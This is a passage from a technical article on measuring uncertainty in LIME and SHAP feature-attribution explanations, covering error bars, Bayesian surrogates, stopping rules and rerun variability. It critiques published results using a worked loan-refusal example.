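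The paper's text puts the share of explanations with interactions at about 71 per cent. Its tables add up to only 2,036 explanations, or 36 per cent:

| Model | Explanations with at least one interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 of 1,400 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 of 1,400 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 of 1,400 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 of 1,400 | 51% |

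The share of explanations in which the method found interactions rises with the complexity of the model, as it should, and varies a great deal between datasets. On German credit data, the method found interactions in 14 of the random forest's 50 explanations. It found them in all 50 on two artificial puzzle datasets and in none on a third.

The depth-1 models were meant to have no interactions, but 205 of their explanations contain at least one. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these interactions to correlations in the data, but interactions computed by overwriting columns are exactly zero for an additive model, however correlated its features are. The scale of the output is a more likely cause. Boosted classifiers of depth 1 are normally additive in the log odds, not in the probability. If two features each add 1 to log odds that start at zero, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and then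 to 0.88, so the feature that comes first contributes more. The study would have counted such effects as interactions if it explained probabilities.

Some of the counts may also reflect interactions too small to matter. On a dataset of spam emails, the depth-1 model had four or more interactions in all 50 explanations, while the depth-2 model had none. The package's published code, *Model Agnostic Sequential Variable Attributions with Interactions*, sets no minimum size for an interaction, so two features with almost no effect can count as an interacting pair if their interaction is larger than their separate effects.

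The ranking rule also misses interactions like the one in the loan case. The 36 per cent is therefore the share of explanations in which iBreakDown displayed a pair, not the share of predictions that depend on an interaction. The ordering spread of each prediction would have measured that dependence directly, but the benchmark did not report it.

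## How are error bars computed for LIME and SHAP?

An error bar shows how large an attribution's sampling error may be, unlike the ordering spread. Researchers have computed error bars for SHAP from the variation between random draws, and for LIME from Bayesian regression.

### Intervals from the background cases

SHAP compares the applicant with the background data, and the software usually works from a sample of it. Merrick and Taly calculate the attributions against one background case at a time, using that case to fill in every absent feature. They prove that the average of these one-to-one comparisons is the SHAP value for the population that the cases come from. The error bar is then the usual one for a mean:

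$$\bar\phi_i\pm1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt N}$$

$N$ is the number of background cases, and $\bar\phi_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $i$'s attributions across them. For the refused loan, suppose the credit score's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.25, because some past borrowers had scores almost as poor as the applicant's and others had much better scores. With 100 background cases, the 95 per cent interval is 0.275 ± 0.049. The calculation requires no extra model runs.

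Merrick and Taly tried this on a model of hourly bicycle rentals, for an hour in which it predicted 210 rentals:

| Background cases | Interval for the hour of the day | Interval for working day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −36 to 15 | −1 to 12 |
| Full test set | 0.0 to 5.1 | 0.6 to 2.0 |

With 100 cases, the estimate for the hour was −10. Without the interval, a user would have concluded that the time of day lowered the prediction, which the full test set contradicts. A sample of 100 was a natural choice because the official KernelSHAP software gave a warning when a user supplied more.

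The narrower interval still describes only an average. In over 60 per cent of the one-to-one comparisons, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature, but the positive and negative values mostly cancelled out. A user who saw only "0.0 to 5.1" might wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses the hour.

The same formula can cover the sampling of feature orderings. The program draws a new random ordering with each background case, records the feature's contribution, and treats each result as one draw. If the choice of ordering adds a standard deviation of 0.10 to the 0.25 in the loan example, the combined standard deviation is 0.27 and the interval widens from ±0.049 to ±0.053. Trying many orderings on each case would therefore narrow the interval very little, and the computing time is better used on more cases.

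This interval assumes that the user has chosen the right population for the background. In a Lending Club example, the intervals were no wider than ±0.0007, but comparing a rejected borrower only with accepted applicants changed the attribution for the debt-to-income ratio from 0.00 to 0.03.

### Why KernelSHAP had no error bars

The combined interval works only if each draw's estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Nobody had shown this for KernelSHAP. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) traces the difficulty of proving it to how KernelSHAP solves its regression.

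KernelSHAP draws $n$ random sets of features to keep. Let $z_k$ be the row of ones and zeros that records the $k$th set, and $v(z_k)$ the model's average output with those features kept. The program calculates

$$\hat A_n=\frac1n\sum_k z_kz_k^\top,\qquad \hat b_n=\frac1n\sum_k z_k\bigl(v(z_k)-v(\mathbf 0)\bigr)$$

The matrix $\hat A_n$ records how often each pair of features appears together in the random sets of features. The vector $\hat b_n$ records how far the output rises above its starting value in the sets that contain each feature. The program computes the attributions by multiplying $\hat b_n$ by the inverse of $\hat A_n$ and adjusting the result to add up to the right total. The combined error is hard to work out because the same random sets affect both $\hat A_n$ and $\hat b_n$, and $\hat A_n$ is inverted.

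Covert and Lee point out that there is no need to estimate the matrix. The program chooses the probabilities of the sets, so it can calculate the true matrix $A$ exactly. Their unbiased version uses $A$ and estimates only $b$, which is a plain average of independent draws. The central limit theorem then applies:

$$\sqrt n\,(\bar\beta_n-\phi)\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$$

Here $\bar\beta_n$ is the vector of estimated attributions, $\phi$ is the vector of exact SHAP values, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that the program can estimate as it runs. Each attribution's variance is therefore proportional to $1/n$, as in LIME.

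The loan case is small enough to check by hand. The program evaluates the empty set and the full set separately, which leaves six sets with one or two features, all equally likely. The exact values of $b$ are 0.150 for the credit score, 0.117 for the loan and 0.075 for the job. With three features, the formula simplifies to multiplying each value by three and subtracting the constant that brings the total to 0.50, which is 0.175. The SHAP values are therefore 0.45 − 0.175 = 0.275 for the credit score, 0.35 − 0.175 = 0.175 for the loan and 0.225 − 0.175 = 0.05 for the job.

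When the program estimates $b$ from random sets instead, the standard errors are:

| Feature | SHAP value | Standard error, 100 independent sets | Standard error, 50 pairs of sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 0.275 | 0.055 | 0.009 |
| Large loan | 0.175 | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| Short time in job | 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.029 |

The last column uses paired sampling, which Covert and Lee proposed for reducing the variance. After each set, the program also evaluates its complement, the features that set left out. When a set pushes an attribution up, its complement tends to push it down. Covert and Lee prove that, in the unbiased version, pairing never increases the variance of any single attribution, even after counting the extra evaluations.

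The job has the largest standard error in the table, even though it contributes exactly 0.05 in every ordering, so its ordering spread is zero. Permutation SHAP would compute the job's attribution exactly from a single ordering. Sampling error therefore depends on both the estimator and the model, and a user can't infer it from the ordering spread.

### Error bars for the original KernelSHAP

The unbiased version of KernelSHAP is easier to analyse than the original but much less precise. Covert and Lee used each version to explain one prediction from a census-income model 250 times, then split the error into bias and variance. Variance made up most of the error in both. The original had almost no bias and much lower variance, so they recommend using it in practice.

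One reason for the difference is that the original fits a regression to the sampled outputs. If a model has no interactions between features, the regression recovers every attribution exactly once it has enough distinct feature sets, so only interactions cause sampling error. The unbiased version is noisy even without interactions.

They then explained 100 cases from each of four datasets and compared how many samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy. The numbers are relative to the fastest version:

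| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original still needs error bars, and Covert and Lee get them from small batches. While the program collects its full sample of $n$ sets, it also computes separate estimates from batches of $m$ sets and measures how much they vary. It then scales the covariance down:

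$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta_n)\approx\frac mn\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta_m)$$

For example, if the credit score's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.04 between batches of 100, its standard error with 1,600 sets is about 0.01, and the 95 per cent interval is about ±0.02. This assumes that the original's variance also falls as $1/n$, which Covert and Lee observed in their experiments but could not prove.

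The program can use the standard error to determine when to stop sampling. Under the proposed rule, it stops once the largest standard error is less than a fraction $t$ of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions, with $t=0.01$ as an example. The program can also forecast the number of samples it will need, because the variance falls at a known rate. In tests on the census data, the forecasts started too high and became more accurate as samples accumulated.

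In the loan case, the gap is 0.275 − 0.05 = 0.225, so the largest standard error has to fall below 0.00225. The unbiased version would need about 80,000 random sets to achieve this, or 16,500 with pairing. Since the model has only six sets to evaluate, a sensible program would evaluate them all and have no sampling error. Sampling is useful for a model with, say, twenty features, which have more than a million sets.

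The rule also works poorly when the attributions are almost equal. In the earlier model that requires two features at once, both SHAP values are 0.5 and the true gap is zero, so the program might never stop. Stopping at a fixed limit, such as a standard error of 0.01, would avoid this.

### Which features are certainly in the top few?

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons, so a bank mostly needs to know which few features rank highest and may not need precise values for every feature. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) uses intervals to identify those top features with fewer samples than it would take to estimate every value precisely.

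The simple approach is to keep sampling until every feature's interval is narrower than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. This wastes samples on features whose place is already clear. Kariyappa and colleagues instead sort the features by their current estimates into the top $k$ and the rest. The program takes the lowest lower bound in the top group and the highest upper bound in the other group, and stops when

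$$\text{highest upper bound among the rest}-\text{lowest lower bound in the top }k\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

Suppose the bank wants the top two reasons for refusing the loan, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, and has these intervals:

| Feature | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 0.275 | 0.215 to 0.335 |
| Large loan | 0.175 | 0.125 to 0.225 |
| Short time in job | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.10 |

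The job's upper bound of 0.10 is below the loan's lower bound of 0.125, so the program can stop. Narrowing the credit score's interval from 0.12 to 0.01 would have taken 144 times as many samples. The bank can now name the credit score and the loan as the main reasons, but it can't yet be sure which matters more because their intervals overlap between 0.215 and 0.225.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every feature in the chosen group has a SHAP value no more than $\varepsilon$ below the true $k$th-highest value. All the intervals must contain their true values at once, so each uses a stricter confidence level of $1-\delta/d$, where $d$ is the number of features. With three features and $\delta=0.05$, that level is 98.3 per cent.

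When the program can sample features separately, it can also use its next samples on the two features that set the bounds in the stopping rule. KernelSHAP can't do this, because each of its samples contributes to every attribution. Kariyappa and colleagues report average fivefold reductions in samples and running time across common credit datasets.

The stated probability is probably somewhat too high. The program checks its intervals repeatedly and stops when they look favourable, so a lucky sample has several chances to end the run too early. The Anchors search widens its bounds to allow for repeated checks, but this program uses the ordinary normal formula, which does not.

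### How BayesLIME calculates its intervals

LIME fits its surrogate by weighted least squares. Slack and colleagues turn the same regression into a probability model:

$$f(z_k)=\phi^\top z'_k+\epsilon_k,\qquad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z_k)}\right)$$

$$\phi\mid\sigma^2\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0,\sigma_0^2)$$

In the first line, the model's output on a perturbation equals the surrogate's output plus an error. Here $\phi$ is the vector of attributions, and $\sigma^2$ sets the size of the errors. In the LIME formula, $\sigma$ was the width of the kernel. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by the proximity weight $\pi_x(z_k)$ allows larger errors on perturbations far from the case.

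The second line gives the priors. The prior on $\sigma^2$ acts as if the analyst had already seen $n_0$ perturbations with an average squared error of $\sigma_0^2$. BayesLIME sets both numbers to one millionth, so this prior has almost no effect.

To get the posterior, let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the $z'_k$, $Y$ the vector of the model's outputs and $\Pi$ the diagonal matrix of proximity weights. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior on $\phi$ gives an exponent of $-1/(2\sigma^2)$ times the left-hand side below. Completing the square gives the right-hand side:

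$$(Y-Z\phi)^\top\Pi(Y-Z\phi)+\phi^\top\phi=(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top V^{-1}(\phi-\hat\phi)+\text{terms without }\phi$$

$$V=(Z^\top\Pi Z+I)^{-1},\qquad \hat\phi=VZ^\top\Pi Y$$

For a given $\sigma^2$, the attributions therefore have a normal distribution with mean $\hat\phi$ and covariance $\sigma^2V$. The mean is also the solution of LIME's ridge regression, so BayesLIME puts error bars around the attributions that LIME would have reported from the same perturbations.

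The data also determine $\sigma^2$. As perturbations accumulate, its posterior concentrates around

$$s^2=\frac1N\left[\sum_k\pi_x(z_k)\bigl(f(z_k)-\hat\phi^\top z'_k\bigr)^2+\hat\phi^\top\hat\phi\right]$$

which is the weighted average squared error plus a term that becomes negligible. The program draws many values of $\phi$ from the posterior and reports the range that holds 95 per cent of them for each feature.

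BayesSHAP uses the same formulas with KernelSHAP's weights in place of LIME's, which makes the assumption about errors harder to defend. With ten features, a set of one feature has 70 times the weight of a set of five, so the formula assumes that the variance of the surrogate's error is 70 times greater on the set of five. KernelSHAP's weights are chosen to make the solution a Shapley value, and there is no reason why the error variance should be inversely proportional to them.

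### Attribution uncertainty and the error term

BayesLIME reports sampling error as an interval around each attribution, and the surrogate's misfit as the error term $\epsilon$. As the number of perturbations $N$ grows, the entries of $V$, the matrix that scales the attributions' posterior covariance, shrink in proportion to $1/N$. Meanwhile $s^2$, the estimate of the error variance, approaches the squared bias of the linear surrogate.

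The refused loan and the earlier fraud model, which outputs 1 when two yes-or-no features disagree, show the difference. With all perturbations weighted equally, the results are approximately:

| Model | Perturbations | 95% interval for each attribution | Standard deviation of the error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 100 | ±0.015 | 0.0375 |
| Loan | 10,000 | ±0.0015 | 0.0375 |
| Fraud | 100 | ±0.20 | 0.5 |
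| Fraud | 10,000 | ±0.02 | 0.5 |

For both models, using 100 times as many perturbations makes the intervals ten times narrower but doesn't change the error term. An error of 0.0375 is small for a default probability, but an error of 0.5 makes the fraud surrogate useless.

Slack and colleagues score explanations by $P(\epsilon=0)$, the height of the error term's distribution at zero. A higher value means smaller errors. It is a density, despite the notation, so it can exceed 1. It would be about 10.6 for the loan model and 0.8 for the fraud model. It also depends on units, so measuring the outputs in percentage points would divide both figures by 100. A user would find the standard deviation in the table easier to interpret.

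### How many more perturbations are needed?

The same formulas can predict the cost of a narrower interval. When LIME keeps each feature in half of the perturbations, each column of $Z$ has a variance of 1/4. The variance of an attribution is then about $4s^2/(\bar\pi N)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the average proximity weight. Slack and colleagues set this equal to the variance the user wants and solve for $N$. If the program has already used $S$ perturbations, the number still to draw, which they call "perturbations-to-go", is

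$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,\bigl[W/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\bigr]^2}-S$$

$W$ is the desired width, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Suppose the first 100 perturbations give $s^2=0.05$ and $\bar\pi=0.5$. For $W=0.1$,

$$G=\frac{4\times0.05}{0.5\times(0.1/1.96)^2}-100\approx154-100=54$$

For $W=0.05$, the total is about 615, so the program needs 515 more.

The paper describes $W$ as the maximum width of the interval and gives the example of a 95 per cent interval narrower than 0.1. But the derivation sets the standard deviation to $W/1.96$, so the interval runs from $\hat\phi-W$ to $\hat\phi+W$ and is $2W$ wide. A user who wants an interval no wider than 0.1 therefore needs to enter 0.05. If they follow the paper's description and enter 0.1, they will draw 54 more perturbations instead of 515 more, and the interval will be twice as wide as they wanted.

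Slack and colleagues tested the forecast on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, starting with 200 perturbations for each image. The average widths were close to the ones requested. This suggests that the experiment and the formula measured width the same way, since mixing the two definitions would have made the widths off by a factor of two.

The number of perturbations needed per image ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones, so no single default can suit all cases. The forecast uses an estimate of $s^2$ from the first perturbations, so it will be too low if they miss a region where the surrogate fits badly.

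### Do the intervals contain the right value?

BayesLIME assumes that the surrogate's errors follow a normal distribution, but in the loan example every error is either +0.0375 or −0.0375. The intervals may still be accurate, because an attribution combines many outputs, so its error is closer to normal.

Slack and colleagues measured interval coverage on two tabular datasets, four classes of ImageNet photographs and seven handwritten digits. They computed 95 per cent intervals from 100 perturbations and checked how often these contained the attribution from 10,000 perturbations.

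| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
| Handwritten digits, seven classes | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

BayesLIME's intervals contained the reference value close to 95 per cent of the time in every setting, with a low of 91.4 per cent. Describing both methods as "well calibrated", as the paper does, is generous to BayesSHAP, which was below 92 per cent in six of the thirteen settings. On COMPAS, its intervals missed the reference value 12.1 per cent of the time, more than twice the stated 5 per cent. The range given for BayesSHAP in the paper's text, 89.2 to 98.4 per cent, leaves out the 87.9 per cent in the paper's table. BayesSHAP's assumption about the variance of the errors may be partly responsible for the low values, but the experiment doesn't test this.

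The results also depend on using a weak prior. On images of the digit 4, BayesLIME's interval coverage fell to 72.2 per cent when the prior acted like 100 earlier perturbations with almost no error. When the prior assumed large errors instead, coverage rose to 100 per cent, which means the intervals were much too wide.

This tests only sampling error, because the reference value comes from the same explainer. The run with 10,000 perturbations uses the same kernel, perturbation method and linear surrogate, so any fault in these affects both the intervals and the reference value. In the fraud model, the reference attributions would be close to zero, and about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain them. BayesLIME would therefore pass the test even though it attributes almost nothing to the only two features the model uses.

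Slack and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for highly non-linear models. They also expect attacks designed to fool LIME and SHAP to work on the Bayesian versions if those versions draw perturbations in the same way.

### Choosing perturbations to narrow the intervals faster

Random sampling can be slow when each run of the model takes a lot of computation. Slack and colleagues therefore suggest focused sampling, which favours perturbations where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. The program draws a batch of candidates, calculates the predictive variance of each from $V$ and $s^2$, and runs the model mostly on those with high variance. On photographs of French bulldogs, the error-term score settled within a couple of hundred model runs, compared with over 1,000 for random sampling.

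Focused sampling, which chooses perturbations instead of drawing them at random, can speed up the calculation but also change the result. If a straight line doesn't fit the model, the best line depends on which perturbations the program uses. Slack and colleagues tested for this bias by comparing the attributions with those from 10,000 random perturbations. After about 1,000 runs, the absolute differences added up to about 0.06, so focused sampling caused little bias on these images.

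Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, object that focused sampling ignores how close a candidate is to the case. Their method, EAGLE, uses the same Bayesian regression and picks the perturbations expected to reduce the uncertainty of the attributions most. They show that this means choosing the candidates with the highest value of

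$$\pi_x(z)\,z^\top Vz$$

The factor $z^\top Vz$ is large when the perturbation would test a combination of features about which there is little information so far. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ favors perturbations close to the case being explained.

They also derive how many perturbations are enough. The number grows in proportion to

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa\nu^2}$$

where $\nu$ is the permitted error, $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it, and $\kappa$ is the least information that a perturbation adds, on average, about any combination of features. Asking for more confidence costs relatively little compared with asking for a smaller error. The proof assumes that the model is linear near the case apart from random noise, so it doesn't apply to a mismatch like the one in the fraud example.

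In the main experiment, each explanation used 500 perturbations. Chugh and colleagues measured how much the top five features overlapped between repeated runs, as the number of shared features divided by the number that appeared in either list. They averaged this over 50 cases per dataset:

| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.834 (Tilia) |
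| German credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.775 | EAGLE |
| Adult income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.822 | EAGLE |
| Magic telescope | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.785 | EAGLE |
| MNIST digits | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.861 | EAGLE |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.825 | 0.920 (GLIME) |

Tilia uses a small decision tree as its surrogate, and GLIME draws its perturbations closer to the case. EAGLE beat LIME and BayesLIME on every dataset, and it needed 310 to 390 perturbations to match the D-efficiency that BayesLIME reached with 500. D-efficiency measures how much the perturbations shrink $V$ compared with the prior.

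These results don't show that EAGLE's intervals are accurate, because neither overlap nor D-efficiency measures interval coverage. D-efficiency doesn't depend on the model's outputs, because $V$ contains only the perturbations and their weights. The same 500 perturbations would therefore get the same score no matter how well the surrogate fits the model. EAGLE's selection rule doesn't use the outputs either, so EAGLE could choose all 500 perturbations before running the model.

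The benefit of selecting perturbations carefully also depends on how slow or expensive the model is to run. On COMPAS, an explanation with 500 perturbations took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with LIME. LIME could therefore process roughly 40,000 perturbations in the time EAGLE takes for 500. Careful selection is worthwhile for a large image model or a service that charges for each query, but for a small credit model it would be simpler to draw more perturbations at random.

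### Agreement between rankings

Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez, in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, measure uncertainty by whether repeated explanations put the features in the same order. They fit many LIME surrogates to different sets of perturbations, rank the features in each and calculate an "ordinal consensus" for every feature. If $F_i$ is the share of surrogates that give the feature rank $i$ or lower, and there are $M$ features, the consensus is

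$$C=1-\frac{2}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\min(F_i,\,1-F_i)$$

Consensus is 1 when every surrogate gives a feature the same rank, and near 0 when about half rank it first and the rest rank it last. Suppose 100 surrogates explain the loan refusal. The credit score ranks first in 80 of them and the loan in the other 20, while the job is always last. The credit score and the loan each get a consensus of 0.8, and the job gets 1.

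In an experiment on a photograph divided into eight patches, Schulz and colleagues found that using more perturbations for each surrogate increased the agreement among surrogates. Fitting more surrogates didn't increase agreement, but it made the overall measures of agreement less variable. A user who sees low consensus should therefore add perturbations, because adding surrogates only makes the measurement of disagreement more precise.

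Consensus is easy to understand, but it doesn't reflect the size of the attributions. Two features with almost equal attributions will keep swapping ranks even when the error in each is tiny. Consensus also depends on the number of features. When Schulz and colleagues divided the photograph into three patches instead of eight, agreement rose. They describe the result as a more certain explanation, though it is also less detailed.

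They also apply the method to an ensemble of five neural networks, taking each perturbation's output from a randomly chosen network, so the spread of the attributions also includes disagreement between the networks. But with enough perturbations, the random choices average out, and every surrogate approaches the same explanation of the networks' average output. High consensus would then not show that the five networks rely on the same features.

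### Uncertainty from a complicated decision boundary

In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024) argue that users need to know about more than sampling error. They give the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels who get the same diagnosis from a model. If the model's decision boundary (the line between one diagnosis and the other) winds back and forth near them, cholesterol may be the main reason for one patient's diagnosis and sodium for the other's, even if neither explanation has any sampling error.

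Their method, GPEC, treats the explanations of other cases as evidence about the explanation of this one. It fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a value from similar cases and gives a variance for the prediction. The similarity $k$ between two cases depends on distances measured along the nearby decision boundary. These distances are longer when the boundary winds, so the similarity is lower. For the case $x^*$, the uncertainty is

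$$k(x^*,x^*)-k(X,x^*)^\top\bigl[K+\sigma^2I\bigr]^{-1}k(X,x^*)$$

$X$ is the set of other cases, $K$ contains the similarities between them, and $\sigma^2$ is the sampling variance of their explanations. GPEC can take $\sigma^2$ from BayesLIME or repeated runs, and sets it to zero when the explainer doesn't sample randomly.

With only one other case, and similarity scaled so that each case has a similarity of 1 to itself, the formula becomes $1-k^2/(1+\sigma^2)$:

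| Boundary near the case | Similarity | Uncertainty when $\sigma^2=0.1$ | Uncertainty with no sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Winding | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Removing the sampling error nearly halves the uncertainty for the straight boundary but hardly changes it for the winding one. A loan officer who saw the higher uncertainty would have reason not to apply one applicant's explanation to another applicant with similar data.

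The 0.75 is not an error bar for the attribution, since GPEC would give the same figure even if TreeSHAP calculated the applicant's SHAP values exactly. In the basic version of the method, the figure would also be the same for the credit score, the loan and the job, because the formula uses one similarity for all features. The formula also leaves out the content of the neighbouring explanations, so the uncertainty would be the same whether similar applicants all had the same main reason for refusal or all had different ones.

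## How much do explanations change when the explainer or the model is rerun?

The most direct way to measure how much an explanation varies is to compute it several times and compare the results. A bank can rerun the explainer on the same model to see the sampling error. It can also retrain the model and explain it again to see how much the explanation depends on the particular model that training produced. DFKI, a German AI research centre, notes in its catalogue of evaluation metrics that reruns on the same model are only informative for explainers with a random component. TreeSHAP with fixed background data, for example, would give the same explanation every time.

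### Early tests of LIME

Zhang and colleagues reran LIME in 2019 and described three sources of variation: the random perturbations, the settings, and differences between cases. To measure the first, they created data with eight features. A decision tree divided the cases into six regions, and three of the features decided the label in each region. They ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region and recorded the three features it selected each time. The selected features could differ from run to run. The settings also affected the explanations, as the earlier example of sampling width showed.

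The test of the third source of uncertainty used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into electronics and cryptography with 92 per cent accuracy. For one post, every run of LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which are relevant to cryptography. For another, LIME mostly chose words unrelated to either topic. This may not be a fault in LIME, because a good explainer should return arbitrary words if the classifier relied on them.

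LIME was much steadier on the COMPAS data. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate the risk scores and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. LIME consistently chose the same five features for both: juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. The researchers called these explanations trustworthy, but the reruns show only that sampling error was small, not that the surrogate fitted the model well.

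Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, found that explanations of some cases are much more stable than others, a difference that an average over all cases would hide. They explained 1,000 cases from each of two datasets and saw two clusters, one with almost no variation between runs and one with clearly more. In a related test, about 69 per cent of LIME's explanations of diabetes records were in the stable group, compared with 28 per cent for an artificial dataset with 100 features.

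They also found almost no correlation between the size of an attribution and how much it varied (0.13 and 0.01 on the two datasets). If large and small attributions vary by similar amounts, the small ones are more likely to change sign or rank.

### Running SHAP five times

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on four datasets, with five types of model from decision trees to neural networks. They computed each explanation five times with KernelSHAP and again with permutation SHAP, using 100 background cases per run because SHAP's tutorials commonly use that number.

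One of their cases is a credit applicant to whom a neural network gave a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credits and the loan's duration. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. The model and the applicant's data were the same in both runs. Over all five runs, the results were:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
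|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

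Hwang and colleagues used separate random seeds for training the model and drawing the background data, and changed one at a time to separate the causes of variation. On the two small datasets, retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than redrawing the background data did, but redrawing had the larger effect on the two large datasets. This is probably because models trained on a few hundred cases differ more from one another than models trained on tens of thousands.

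They compared explanations in several ways. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between attributions. The top-three measure records whether two runs choose the same three features, and a third measure compares the full rankings, with more weight on the top. These are the results for the neural network in the example, with randomly drawn background data and KernelSHAP:

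| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| Census income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the last dataset, the leading feature differed between two runs more than 40 per cent of the time. On German credit and diabetes, the leading feature was much more reliable than the other two in the top three.

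By Euclidean distance, almost no pair of runs counted as disagreeing. Hwang and colleagues call this an "illusion of stability", but the contrast depends partly on their thresholds. They compared each measure with a random baseline. For distance, the baseline divides a total attribution of $T=0.4$ randomly among the features, with feature $i$ getting a share $s_i$ on average. Two such random explanations $X$ and $Y$ have an expected squared distance of

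$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X-Y\rVert^2=2T^2\;\frac{1-\sum_i s_i^2}{1+\kappa}$$

where a higher $\kappa$ means less variation between the random explanations. The threshold is the lowest square root of this quantity across the settings they tried. With ten features it is about 0.125, which occurs when three features share 80 per cent of the total on average and $\kappa$ is 15. Two runs could swap attributions of 0.08 and 0.01, a distance of 0.099, and still count as agreeing.

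The threshold for the top three is much stricter. Its baseline comes from randomly shuffling a common ranking, which sets the threshold so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it. The percentages in the table therefore show how often the top three changed. The figures for the leading feature use no threshold, so they are the clearest evidence that the variation matters.

When KernelSHAP drew feature sets at random, the seed meant to control the draw had no effect, so Hwang and colleagues don't attribute all the explainer's variation to the background data. This mainly affects German credit, where 16 features give 65,536 possible sets and the program evaluated at most 1,024. With ten features or fewer, that limit is high enough to cover every set. When every run on German credit used the full training data as background, the top three still changed in roughly 9 to 13 per cent of pairs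 for the two neural networks, probably because of the uncontrolled draw.

More background data helped but did not always solve the problem. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of background cases from 100 to 1,600 reduced changes in the top three features from 49 to 19 per cent. A method called CTE, which picks 100 cases that together resemble the full dataset, reduced changes in the leading feature from 42.9 to 32.0 per cent.

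KernelSHAP's ten-feature limit can make reruns differ even more. On heart-rhythm data with 278 features, pairs of runs shared on average only about five of their ten features, and the top three differed in about 80 per cent of pairs.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs instead of one. One run over 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or less than ten seconds per applicant. Repeating runs over a whole dataset is therefore slow, but a bank could run five explanations of a disputed refusal in under a minute.

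### Why small errors change the ranking

How often two features swap places depends on the gap between their attributions as well as on the size of the errors. Suppose the true gap is $\Delta$ and each attribution has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that a single run puts the two features in the wrong order is

$$p=\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

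where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them gets the order wrong, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. With $\sigma=0.01$:

| Gap between attributions | One run gets the order wrong | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Almost never | Almost never |
| 0.02 | 8% | 14% |
| 0.008 | 29% | 41% |
| 0.002 | 44% | 49% |

The first row uses the gap between the credit score and the loan from the refused-loan example, and the third uses the gap between the checking account and the credit amount from the German credit case. The errors are the same size in every row, so the Euclidean distance between runs would be about the same, but the ranking is reliable only in the first row.

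Swapping two nearly equal attributions is not always a serious error, since either order describes the model about equally well. It matters more when the bank reports only the top three features, because a tiny difference can then keep a feature out of the applicant's explanation. Errors in the actual explanations are not fully independent, because the attributions have to add up to the same total.

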